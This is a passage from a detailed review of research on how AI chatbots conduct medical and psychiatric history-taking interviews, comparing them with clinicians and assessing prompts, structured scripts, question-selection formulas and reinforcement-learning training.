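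Yang and colleagues used a model to rate these interviews. GPT-5.5 scored 4 out of 5 for professional interviewing and 1 for empathy, while Qwen3-14B scored 1 and 4. GPT-5.5 also elicited far more of the patient's record, but that may be because Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, was worse at working out what to ask. Without its first three sentences, Qwen3-14B's reply would have been "Can you tell me more?", which is no better than the full reply at distinguishing a hallucination from a noisy neighbor.

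The average scores suggest that empathy and professional interviewing are largely independent skills. Their correlation across the 11 language models in the results table is about −0.18, which is negligible with so few models. QwQ-32B had the best interviewing score of the models and one of the higher empathy scores (2.13). Baichuan-M2 had the lowest empathy score of the models (1.29) and also interviewed poorly (2.85). The human experts do fit the idea of a trade-off, since they scored highest for interviewing and lowest for empathy (1.22). They may have seen little reason to comfort a simulated patient, as the psychiatrists in the 2023 study suggested about their own interviews.

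A single message can express sympathy and ask a follow-up question. In the walk-in clinic, the operator told the patient with back pain that it sounded really bothersome and then asked when it occurred. The chatbot told a patient who had come about anxiety and depression that it was sorry to hear this and asked for specific symptoms, and the patient listed five. Li and colleagues suggest that such sympathy may encourage disclosure, though the patient may simply have been answering the question.

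One of those five symptoms was not wanting to wake up in the morning, which could mean exhaustion, dread of the day or a wish to be dead. The breakdown by question indicates that the chatbot never asked which. Its sympathy hadn't stopped it from asking about symptoms, but it treated the list as a complete answer.

### The cost of asking more

Clinicians have good reasons not to pursue every answer. The standard sequence in *AnchorSIPS* has nine steps, and applying it to all nine symptoms of major depression would take 81 questions. Its planner shortens the sequence for guarded patients who say little. When a patient at the walk-in clinic described their family's illnesses as "Too many to list", the human operator moved on, perhaps because the patient had come about a swollen jaw and didn't seem to want to go into detail.

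Too many questions can also make patients feel that nobody is listening. The guidelines used by Bentley and colleagues mark a chatbot down for repeating safety questions when nothing suggests that the risk has increased. In the last part of the conversations scripted by Nepal and colleagues, the user asked to change the subject and turned to medieval history. GPT-5.6 Luna still asked about the user's safety in 90.7% of its replies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 0.7%. Persistence may be right after someone says they will end their life today, but repeated questions after they have changed the subject could also drive them away. The study can't show whether persistence would do more good than harm, because its user followed a script.

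The evidence that follow-up questions damage rapport is weak. Of the three chatbots based on ChatGPT in the 2023 study, volunteers gave the highest ratings to the one that asked the most follow-up questions per topic. The human operators in the walk-in clinic asked roughly three follow-up questions per patient, and their conversations averaged 17.8 turns, slightly more than the chatbot's 15.5. One patient found the operator less personable than they had hoped, but another called the conversation a "Great interaction".

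A chatbot can ask a follow-up question without keeping other patients waiting, although the patient still has to read it and type an answer. GPT-4o had a fixed number of messages in the Johns Hopkins interviews, and it used one to ask about concentration when it could have asked what "tired of everything" meant.

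## Interviews about physical symptoms

A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain can listen to the heart, record its electrical activity and order a blood test. Such exams and tests can sometimes make up for a poor interview, though they rarely can in psychiatry. But the doctor still uses the interview to decide what to examine and test. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the interview alone is enough for 60% to 80% of diagnoses in some settings.

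Interviews about physical symptoms also require coverage, screening and follow-up questions. The interviewer has to cover topics such as the presenting complaint, earlier illnesses, medicines and illness in the family. In place of psychiatric screening, the interviewer does a systems review, asking about symptoms elsewhere in the body that the patient hasn't mentioned. Specialists have rated one chatbot above physicians on both coverage and the systems review. Other chatbots have done much worse when ordinary people consulted them.

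### AMIE against primary care physicians

The chatbot with the better ratings is Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). Tu and colleagues started with PaLM 2, an older Google language model, and trained it partly on about 89,000 transcripts of real medical visits. Because real visits cover too few conditions, they also trained it on simulated visits. One copy of the model played the patient and another played the doctor. A third copy, which was given the correct diagnosis, criticized the doctor's performance, and the doctor then interviewed the same patient again. Each round of training used 11,686 of these conversations, covering 5,230 conditions.

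The test followed the format of a medical school examination with standardized patients. Twenty actors in Canada and India played 159 cases. For each case, the actor had one typed conversation with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Twenty physicians took part, and each conversation lasted at most 20 minutes. Three specialists then rated both interviews. Having AMIE and a physician interview the same actor about the same case avoids the main weakness of the 2023 study, in which chatbots and psychiatrists questioned different patients.

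The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The specialists' two exceptions were when to refer a patient for an in-person or video consultation and whether the interviewer had made anything up, so AMIE scored significantly higher on every scale for history-taking. These ratings deserve some weight because the specialists also had notes on each case, including important points that a good history would bring out. The notes made it easier to notice a missing question than it would have been from the transcript alone.

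AMIE's list of possible diagnoses was also more likely than the physicians' lists to include the correct one. The physicians listed about five diagnoses on average and AMIE listed ten, which gave AMIE more chances to be right. But AMIE's first diagnosis was also correct more often than the physicians' first diagnosis.

### Better interpretation of similar histories

Tu and colleagues tested whether AMIE's advantage came from its questions or its reasoning by having it make diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' interviews. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own interviews, and more accurate than those of the physicians who had conducted the interviews. The physicians had apparently obtained the necessary information but interpreted it less accurately. Both kinds of interview had a similar number of turns, and patients used a similar number of words in each. When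 the researchers shortened the transcripts, the first ten turns of either kind were usually enough for AMIE to produce an accurate list of possible diagnoses.

It is unclear why the specialists rated AMIE's history-taking higher if the two kinds of interview were equally useful for diagnosis. AMIE may have asked more about things that affect treatment but not diagnosis, such as current medicines. Its messages were also longer and better organized, which may have made its interviews look more thorough. Tu and colleagues suggest that its longer messages could partly explain its higher empathy ratings.

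The format favored AMIE in other ways. Its designers had built it for typed conversations, while the physicians had only two practice sessions in a medium they rarely use for taking a history. The physicians also couldn't examine the patient or hear whether the patient was breathless. Only ten of the 159 cases mainly involved patients with no new worrying diagnosis, although much of primary care consists of ruling out disease. AMIE also did better in those cases, but ten are too few for a reliable comparison.

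Tu and colleagues left out psychiatric cases, so their results don't directly contradict the psychiatric studies. They also didn't report how many necessary questions each interviewer missed or how many unclear answers each followed up. In a separate test with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had low English literacy, so follow-up questions might be especially important for such patients.

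### Real patients with a physician watching

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of AMIE on 100 patients with urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. This version used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without additional medical training. Halfway through, the researchers switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were taking too long.

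Each patient had a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE took a history, summarized it so the patient could correct mistakes, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with a clinician. The clinic's staff received the transcript and a summary before the visit. Three physicians later rated each of the conversations with the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The table gives the number of conversations at each median rating.

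| Part of the history | Very favorable | Favorable | Neutral | Unfavorable or very unfavorable | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting complaint | 97 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Systems review | 96 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Past medical history | 83 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medication history | 81 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Family history | 43 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 43 |

AMIE did best on the current problem and slightly worse on the patient's background. Raters scored family history in 55 conversations, and 48 of those ratings were favorable or very favorable. They gave no rating in another 43 because they considered it acceptable to omit family history, which is reasonable for something like a sprained ankle.

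These are excellent scores, but the physicians did not rate the clinicians' own interviews, so the study can't show whether AMIE took a better history than the clinicians did. The physicians also had no prepared list of what each real patient could have told AMIE, so they may have missed some of the same things it did.

A physician watched every conversation through screen sharing, with instructions to intervene if the patient was in danger or distress, or if the conversation might cause clinical harm. No conversation had to be stopped. That is reassuring, though if 3% of such conversations needed stopping, a run of 100 without a stop would still occur about 5% of the time:

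0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The supervisors stepped in with remarks three times. In one case, the supervisor clarified the patient's symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. AMIE's questions had apparently not ruled it out, and without a supervisor it might have remained a possibility until the appointment.

Clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded patients with mental health complaints. The researchers removed one patient partway through because the real concern was mental health, although the appointment was for something else. Such patients will still use a chatbot that takes histories only for physical complaints, since someone who books an appointment about tiredness may be depressed.

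### Diagnoses that were not independent

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%) and put it first in 55 (56%). For comparison, *SymptomAI* (2026) puts the diagnostic accuracy of traditional symptom checkers at 20% to 40%, though with different patients. Physicians who compared AMIE's lists with the clinicians' lists, without knowing which was which, judged them equal in 67 cases, preferred the clinicians' list in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13.

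The clinicians had much more information than AMIE. They could examine their patients and read their medical records, and in most of the visits for which they returned a survey, they had also seen AMIE's transcript. AMIE did well to produce lists of similar quality from a typed conversation alone. But clinicians who had read AMIE's history weren't working independently of it. Among those who answered the survey, 57% thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit.

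The 90% figure is also less certain because AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses it was scored against. Reviewers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. In 35 cases, no test or specialist had confirmed it, so it depended on the judgment of a clinician who might have read AMIE's suggestions. Accuracy was somewhat lower in the 46 cases with a confirming test, though the difference was not significant.

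AMIE became more accurate as it asked more questions only in the conversations where it ended up ranking the correct diagnosis first. In the others, it was about as accurate at the end as at the start, but it still became more confident. Qwen's interview with the bipolar II patient went wrong in a similar way.

### Physicians who could see and hear the patient

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares physicians with chatbots in a format closer to ordinary telemedicine. It covers 120 telehealth encounters, 30 in each of four groups. Primary care physicians did at least as well as a system called AI co-clinician on every overall measure of consultation quality. They scored 84% for differential diagnosis, compared with 73% for the system, but the margins of error overlap because there were so few encounters.

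Some of the largest differences were in history-taking. The physicians scored higher for empathy and were more thorough in asking about past illnesses and reviewing other body systems, two areas in which AMIE had done better than physicians in the typed test of 2025. These results suggest that typing put the physicians in that study at a disadvantage. However, AI co-clinician is a different system from the AMIE tested then, and speaking with a patient in real time may be harder for a language model than exchanging messages.

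### What gets lost when a model has to ask

A model that can diagnose a written case can still fail to obtain the same facts from a patient. Johri, Jeong and colleagues measured this failure in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (2025), using a test called CRAFT-MD. The test used 2,000 written cases from 12 specialties, most taken from questions for the US medical licensing exam. A language model played each patient, and the model under test had to ask questions until it was confident of the diagnosis.

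The models are old. The best of them was GPT-4, which gave these percentages of correct diagnoses:

| Information available to GPT-4 | With four answer choices | Without choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its own interview | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Summary of its own interview | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

When GPT-4 was given answer choices, having to conduct the interview lowered its accuracy by 19.3 percentage points. Summarizing the conversation in a paragraph recovered 4.2 of those points, which suggests that GPT-4 had some difficulty combining facts scattered over many messages. The other 15.1 points probably reflect facts that never came up. Without answer choices, accuracy fell by 22.2 points, and a summary recovered less than one.

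Better questions could not have recovered everything in the written cases, because these can include findings from a physical examination. In one case printed in the paper, the patient's blisters broke only under firmer pressure, which a doctor would discover by touching them. GPT-4 was instructed to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, but not about examination findings.

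Dermatologists also read some of the interviews about skin diseases. They judged that GPT-4 had gathered a complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5 and 9% for Mistral-v2-7b, a small open model. 53% of GPT-4's interviews contained enough information for an expert to identify a single most likely diagnosis. The simulated patients usually answered fully but tended to leave something out when the model asked several questions at once. GPT-4o also combined questions in the Johns Hopkins pilot.

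No clinicians interviewed these patients, so the chatbots' loss of accuracy can't be compared with that of clinicians. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, which used neurosurgical examination questions, also reports lower accuracy in conversations than on written cases. The paper notes that gathering information through conversation is difficult for humans too, as Roter and Hall found with physicians.

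### When members of the public describe the problem

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied members of the public instead of using actors or simulated patients. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about common health problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care they needed, from self-care at home to an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

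The chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. Participants who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without an assigned chatbot as among chatbot users. Chatbot users were no better than that group at choosing care, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

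The conversations show roughly where the information was lost. Averaged over the three chatbots, a relevant condition came up in 68.6% of conversations:

lost before a relevant condition came up: 94.9 − 68.6 = 26.3 points

lost between the conversation and the final answer: 68.6 − 34.5 = 34.1 points

More than half of the loss therefore occurred after the chatbot had made a useful suggestion. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among them. The problem here is communicating a conclusion, and a diagnostic interview alone can't solve it.

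The other 26 points are more relevant to the interview. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either because the chatbot asked or on their own initiative, while the other nine did not.

Participants left out important facts, but the study didn't count the questions the chatbots should have asked or show how many of the seven later additions were answers to questions. We therefore can't tell how much of the 26-point loss better interviewing would have prevented. In a clinic, though, finding out what the patient hasn't mentioned is the doctor's job, as Bean and colleagues also argue, because patients may not know which of their symptoms matter.

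Chatbots also often answer a medical question when they should first ask one. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians had a separate category for these errors. One example they were given is a parent who mentions that their child passed out during a sporting event. A chatbot that doesn't ask about possible heart problems has missed a critical part of the history, even if everything it says is true.

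The participants in the study by Bean and colleagues were not ill. They had to pick out the relevant symptoms from a description, and they may have had less reason to persist than someone with a severe headache. But a frightened patient might explain things less clearly. The study also used chatbots from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the humans did. They also found different scenarios easy. Since the simulated participants also had to choose a final answer, some of their advantage may have come from using the chatbot's suggestions better. Even so, a chatbot that interviews simulated patients well may do much worse with the public.

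### Possible diagnoses without an interview

Physicians also need to produce a sensible list of possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis, while they still have little information. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), mostly from Mass General Brigham and Harvard Medical School, tested 21 models on 29 written cases presented in stages. The questions covered the differential diagnosis first, then tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, with optional reasoning settings turned off.

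The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis. But an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Like Schmidgall and colleagues' all-or-nothing measure, this gives a mostly correct answer the same score as an entirely wrong one.

In a separate statistical analysis, the gap was smaller but still large. Accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, and the gap appeared in both new and old models.

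Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. Their scoring can't establish this, because a model could also fail by listing too many diagnoses. No clinicians took the test, and the models never had to ask a patient anything. DIPSY provides better evidence that models settle too early, because its chatbots had to conduct interviews.

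### Why the results differ so much

One reason is the chatbots' instructions. Bean and colleagues let participants lead the conversation, and some asked narrow questions such as whether stress could be the cause. AMIE had to take a history before it suggested anything. Its newer version had no special medical training, so a general model may interview well if its designers give it a suitable structure. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) supports this. In the study, which Google offered to 5,960 US adults through its health app, clinicians rated conversations with structured chatbots as more comprehensive than those with a minimally instructed one, though there were no human interviewers for comparison.

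The patients also matter, because someone who types a quick question into a chatbot at home may give it much less information than the patients in these studies did. An actor playing a patient has studied the case and knows to answer the doctor's questions. The Boston patients were real, but they had agreed to take part, used a computer, could get a supervisor's help with technical problems, and had an appointment to prepare for.

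A third of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In Boston, AMIE got credit if the right diagnosis was among its first seven, even if its questions had not helped distinguish that diagnosis from the other six. Such a list is useful to a clinician who can then examine the patient or order tests. It would be less useful for telling bipolar II disorder from major depression, where the next step is usually to ask another question.

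Follow-up questions are the least studied part of these interviews. The closest measure in the Boston study is a general rating for gathering information, which covers open-ended questions, clarification and the full effect of the illness. Raters gave AMIE the highest score on it in 84 of 98 conversations, and the supervisors praised its follow-up questions. AMIE did much better than the older GPT-4 chatbot did with Li and colleagues' walk-in patients, but nobody counted the unclear answers that AMIE did not follow up on.

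## What better prompts, interview scripts and training change

A chatbot may fail to ask about family history because nobody told it to, because it used up its messages on other topics, or because it ended the interview too soon. A better prompt should solve the first problem but may do little for the other two, so how much each remedy helps is evidence about what caused the gap. An early hint came from the prompt revisions of 2023, in which listing topics raised coverage of those topics, but the chatbots still rarely screened for other disorders, which the list left out.

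Since then, researchers have tried longer prompts, fixed scripts, a formula for choosing questions, note-taking, and training on thousands of simulated interviews.

### Longer prompts and time to reason

*Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, 2026) tested two changes to the same chatbot at Kyoto University. The chatbot used Qwen3-14B, a small open model that can reply directly or first write out reasoning that the patient doesn't see.

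The detailed prompt set out a whole medical interview. The chatbot had to explore the main symptom, ask about symptoms elsewhere in the body, and ask questions to support or rule out several possible diagnoses. It then had to ask about past illnesses, treatment, family history, and smoking and alcohol, in that order. With the minimal prompt, the chatbot only had to interview the patient, ask one question at a time and stop when appropriate. Combining the two prompts with the two ways of replying gave four chatbots. A commercial symptom checker with fixed multiple-choice questions served as a baseline.

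Six people without medical training played 66 primary care patients, presenting each case to all five systems. Physicians had made a checklist for each case from its written description. The table shows the average percentage of checklist items that each system elicited.

| | Detailed prompt, reasoning | Detailed prompt, no reasoning | Minimal prompt, reasoning | Minimal prompt, no reasoning | Fixed questions |
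|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 72.3 | 59.8 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 51.1 |
| Presenting complaint | 79.0 | 77.3 | 69.5 | 60.4 | 62.6 |
| Associated symptoms | 80.1 | 76.0 | 78.7 | 75.8 | 64.7 |
| Past illnesses | 93.0 | 36.0 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 94.7 |
| Family history | 98.2 | 7.1 | 58.9 | 21.4 | 3.6 |
| Social history | 45.3 | 12.0 | 19.3 | 21.1 | 11.4 |

The detailed prompt and reasoning each added about six points alone and 18 together. The lower rows show why. With the detailed prompt, reasoning made little difference to questions about the current illness but raised coverage of family history from 7.1% to 98.2%. Both chatbots had the same prompt, so a missing instruction can't explain the 7.1%. Without reasoning, the chatbot did worse on family history with the detailed prompt than with the minimal one.

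Thawinwisan observed that the chatbots without reasoning tended to stay with the topics that came early in the prompt. The software also ended every interview after 15 turns, a limit that neither prompt mentioned. A chatbot that followed the long instructions about the current illness too literally could easily run out of turns before asking about the patient's family. Reasoning may have helped the chatbots decide when to move on. A higher limit might have helped too, but the study didn't analyze how interview length affected coverage.

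Social history scores were low because the detailed prompt restricted this part of the interview to smoking and alcohol, while the checklists also included occupation and lifestyle. As in 2023, part of the measured gap came from a mismatch between what the researchers told the chatbot to ask and what they scored.

These results concern one small model, and the checklists contained only what the written cases mentioned. Sensible questions about anything else received no credit, so the scores are weak evidence about screening.

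### Scripts that don't allow skipping

A prompt can tell a chatbot to ask about mania, but the chatbot may still not do it. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAGI*, took this decision away from the interviewing model. Their system follows the MINI, a structured interview, and divides the work among four components, which the researchers call agents:

1. The navigation agent chooses the next MINI item from the answers so far.
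2. The question agent puts the item into words that suit the conversation, explains unclear terms and offers support if the patient is upset.
3. The judgment agent decides whether the reply settles the item. If it doesn't, the question agent asks again. After five turns without a clear answer, the patient has to choose between the MINI's wording and an alternative.
4. The diagnosis agent checks the answers against each criterion and records which replies support its conclusion.

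If a patient changes the subject, the system returns to the unanswered item. In the Johns Hopkins pilot, GPT-4o tended to move from a disclosure about self-harm to a question about concentration. This system would be much less likely to do that, because a sign of suicidal thoughts leads to a set of further questions about risk.

Bi and colleagues compared this system with four simpler chatbots, using simulated participants. Experts rated the completeness of the interviews at 3.50 out of 5 for MAGI, 3.43 for a chatbot with DSM-5 criteria and other reference knowledge, 3.37 for one that followed the MINI's decision tree without the other components, and 3.35 for one with plain instructions. The MINI alone added almost nothing, and even the full system's advantage was small for a five-point scale. The ratings were also overall impressions that took logical structure into account. Because MAGI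 is designed to prevent skipped items, counting them would be a better test.

The second part of the evaluation tested diagnosis from 1,002 interviews. GPT-4o agreed more closely with psychologists when it had to check each criterion in turn. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.34 to 0.54 for depression and from 0.36 to 0.94 for suicide risk. The interviews had already taken place, so these gains came from interpreting them better.

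Even with a script, interpretation can go wrong. In one case in the paper, a participant described worries that occurred every few days. The diagnosis agent marked the six-month requirement for generalized anxiety disorder as met, though DSM-5 requires worry on more days than not. It also counted stomach spasms as muscle tension. The forced choice carries a similar risk. A patient who is unsure whether a past high was unusual may pick the nearer of two phrases, so the item looks settled even though nobody has found out what the high was like.

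The tests covered only depression, generalized anxiety, social anxiety and suicide risk, and Bi and colleagues leave complex comorbidity to future work. A version with the MINI's module on mania would ask the woman who feels down whether she has had past periods of elevated mood, but how well the system would interpret her answer is unknown.

### Choosing the question that best separates the candidates

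A script puts many of the same questions to everyone. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, instead built a system that chooses each question according to the diagnoses still in play. It works in rounds:

1. A language model lists five possible diagnoses and gives each a confidence score.
2. It writes questions that would count against the leading diagnosis and in favor of one of the others, plus one question meant to uncover a diagnosis not on the list.
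3. For each question, it estimates how the list would change after a "yes" and after a "no".
4. The system asks the question with the highest score and uses the answer to update its confidence in each diagnosis.

The interview ends after ten questions, or earlier if one diagnosis is far enough ahead.

The main part of the score is expected information gain, the amount by which a question should reduce uncertainty. Uncertainty here means entropy, H. For two diagnoses, H is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

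information gain = H(now) − ½ × [H(after "yes") + H(after "no")]

Suppose a man has chest pain, and a heart attack and pancreatitis seem equally likely. If he were asked about back pain, a "yes" would raise the probability of pancreatitis to 80% and a "no" would lower it to 20%. Either answer would leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty.

information gain = 1 − ½ × (0.72 + 0.72) = 0.28 bits

A question about how bad the pain is might leave both diagnoses at 50% whatever the answer, so its information gain would be zero. The full score gives information gain a weight of 0.5. A second term, weighted 0.35, favors questions for which "yes" and "no" lead to unrelated diagnoses, as judged by their ICD-11 chapters. A third term, weighted 0.15, favors keeping a broad range of possibilities open.

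Wong and colleagues describe a similar case, a 50-year-old man who has had severe lower chest pain for an hour. Without the scoring rule, a chatbot asked about symptoms including breathlessness, palpitations, swollen legs and left arm pain, and diagnosed a heart problem. With the rule, the chatbot asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

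The researchers tested the system on 469 written cases after hiding everything except the patient's demographics and main symptom. With Llama 3.3 70B, the system's first diagnosis was right 26.9 percentage points more often than when the model diagnosed without asking anything. Most of that gain came from asking questions, since the rule and probability updates added only 5.7 points over an ordinary chatbot that asked questions.

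The benefit was smaller with a stronger model. On one of the three sets of cases, the system raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 48.1% to 50.4% and Llama's from 41.2% to 46.1%. GPT-5.1 alone was more accurate on these cases than Llama with the system.

Some of the improvement might also disappear with real patients. The simulated patient had the complete case, including test results, and gave clear answers. In a separate test that hid one type of information at a time, the system did especially well at recovering scan and laboratory findings, which few patients could report accurately.

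### Why the rule may undervalue screening

The formula gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, although patients usually answer "no" to a screening question. In the earlier invented example, 15% of patients who seek help for depression have bipolar disorder. After a question about past highs, the probability of bipolar disorder is 55% for those who say "yes" and 6% for those who say "no". The uncertainty is 0.61 bits before the question, 0.99 after a "yes" and 0.31 after a "no".

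with equal weights: 0.61 − ½ × (0.99 + 0.31) = −0.04 bits

The gain is negative, so by this measure the question is slightly worse than one that changes nothing, such as another question about sleep. A "yes" does increase the uncertainty, because the interviewer can no longer assume that the patient has ordinary depression. But this is exactly what a screening question is for. In the example, only 19% of patients say "yes". With the answers weighted by how often they occur, the question is clearly useful:

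with actual frequencies: 0.61 − (0.19 × 0.99 + 0.81 × 0.31) = 0.17 bits

The other two terms do little to correct this. Depression and bipolar disorder are in the same ICD-11 chapter, so the term that rewards unrelated diagnoses adds nothing.

In practice, a language model supplies the probabilities, and they may be quite different from these. If the model jumped to 90% confidence in bipolar disorder after a single "yes", the formula would favor the question only because the model had given the answer too much weight. Wong and colleagues used cases from general medicine and didn't test the system on this kind of choice. Still, a rule that makes ordinary diagnosis more efficient could lead a chatbot to skip rare but important alternatives.

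### A notepad, reference material and a second model

Mohammadi and colleagues let the language model choose its questions but gave it a private notepad and reference material. The notepad in their system, PsyCIDRA, has five sections: evidence, topics covered, unresolved issues, possible diagnoses, and a plan for the next one to three questions. If an early answer is vague, the model can note this and return to it later. It can also look up ICD-11 criteria and consult 60 short guides written by experts. The guide for guarded patients, for example, recommends asking shorter questions and respecting a refusal to answer.

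When the interview ends, a separate diagnostic model reads the transcript. Before it names or withholds a diagnosis, it has to list which findings are present, denied, unclear or never assessed.

The researchers compared both parts with versions of the same language model given plain instructions. They tried every combination of interviewer and diagnostic model on 53 simulated patients. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was correct with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, which they ran without reasoning.

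| Interviewer | Diagnostic model | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 73.6% | 62.3% |
| Plain | PsyCIDRA | 75.5% | 71.7% |
| PsyCIDRA | Plain | 83.0% | 64.2% |
| PsyCIDRA | PsyCIDRA | 83.0% | 77.4% |

Terra's improvement came almost entirely from the interviews, while Luna's depended more on the diagnostic model. The same remedy can thus address different weaknesses in different language models. But the evidence is weak, since Terra's gain of 9.4 percentage points amounts to five patients.

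The researchers had used these 53 patients while developing the system, so they tested it on 81 new ones. It diagnosed 49 of them correctly (60.5%), compared with 42 (51.9%) for the plain version. Accuracy fell from the first group to the second, probably because the new patients had a wider range of disorders. More than half had something other than a mood, anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, compared with about a sixth of the first group.

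In a smaller test of the simulation's realism, two psychology experts interviewed 30 simulated patients built in the same way, also with a limit of 16 exchanges. Their first diagnosis was the intended one in 29 cases (97%). These were different cases and may have been easier, so the result isn't directly comparable with PsyCIDRA's 60.5%. But it suggests that short typed interviews with these patients can yield enough information for a diagnosis.

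### What the human interviews added

The 101 human volunteers talked to either PsyCIDRA or the plain interviewer. Two psychologists then read each transcript and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. PsyCIDRA's conclusion matched theirs in 39 of 49 interviews (79.6%), and the plain interviewer's matched in 34 of 52 (65.4%). If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

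Mohammadi and colleagues tested diagnosis separately from questioning by giving all 101 transcripts to both diagnostic models. The psychologists thought 58 transcripts didn't support a diagnosis. PsyCIDRA's diagnostic model also withheld a diagnosis for 39 of these, compared with 27 for the plain model. On the 43 transcripts that did support a diagnosis, PsyCIDRA ranked the psychologists' choice first in 29 cases and the plain model did so in 26. The clearest benefit was therefore fewer unsupported diagnoses from finished transcripts.

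The psychologists rated PsyCIDRA's interviews higher than the plain version's for rapport and conversational flow, but slightly lower for diagnostic inquiry. In 46 simulated interviews, PsyCIDRA again did better mainly on rapport and flow, and the two versions had similar ratings for inquiry.

These ratings are hard to reconcile with Terra's better diagnoses from PsyCIDRA's simulated interviews. Perhaps the interviewer asked a few more decisive questions without seeming more thorough overall, or the small difference in accuracy was due to chance. Either way, psychologists didn't rate the questioning higher when the chatbot had reference material and a place to list unresolved issues. With human volunteers, the chatbot had a way to track gaps but apparently didn't use it well enough to close more of them.

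### Rewarding a whole interview

Schmidgall and colleagues changed the model itself, using reinforcement learning to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The chatbot interviewed each simulated patient several times, and a second language model graded the interviews. The training then made the chatbot more likely to repeat the kinds of choices it had made in interviews that scored above the group's average.

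About half of the training used psychiatric patients, drawn from 48,243 generated cases. The rest was mostly general medical cases, which help the model recognize physical illnesses that resemble psychiatric ones, and extra practice in taking a history. The simulated patients' moods changed during the conversation, and how much they disclosed depended on how the chatbot treated them.

In simplified form, the reward for an interview is:

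reward = 3 × clinical score − clinical penalty − safety penalty − length and error penalty

The clinical score runs from 0 to 1 and covers diagnosis, treatment plans, history-taking, communication and notes. Clinical penalties include 2 points for settling on a diagnosis or stopping before checking the main alternatives, and safety penalties include 1.5 points for missing a critical question. Only the largest penalty in each group counts. Interviews shorter than 30 turns have no length penalty, but from there it rises steadily from 0.1 points to 1 point at 40 turns.

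Suppose the chatbot interviews the woman who feels down and earns a clinical score of 0.7, but never asks about mania. If the grader applies both penalties, the reward is

3 × 0.7 − 2 − 1.5 = −1.4

If it asks about mania, takes 35 turns and has the same clinical score, the reward is

3 × 0.7 − 0.55 = 1.55

Training that penalizes a model for stopping early strongly encourages it to keep asking questions, even if the interview runs somewhat longer. A prompt telling the model to be thorough doesn't add that penalty.

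In tests on 127 new simulated patients, the trained chatbot missed at least one critical topic in 60.6% of interviews, compared with 96.9% before training. This all-or-nothing measure doesn't show how much ordinary coverage improved. As an illustration, suppose each patient had ten critical topics and the chatbot was equally likely to cover each one, independently of the others. The untrained chatbot's chance of covering a given topic would be about 71%, and the trained one's about 91%:

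1 − 0.71¹⁰ ≈ 97%

1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 61%

This would be a large improvement, but in this illustration the trained chatbot would still miss about one topic in eleven. The most common problem with both versions was that they tended to end the interview before the patient had revealed everything relevant. The trained chatbot stopped after a median of 16 turns, and the original after nine.

### Sixty patients played by psychiatrists

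The researchers then tested whether the improvement held with people. They recruited 32 psychiatrists to play 60 of the patients. A detailed description of each patient set out the history and what to reveal under which conditions. The same psychiatrist played each patient twice, once with the trained chatbot and once with the original, at least 48 hours apart and without knowing which was which. Another 15 psychiatrists rated the transcripts.

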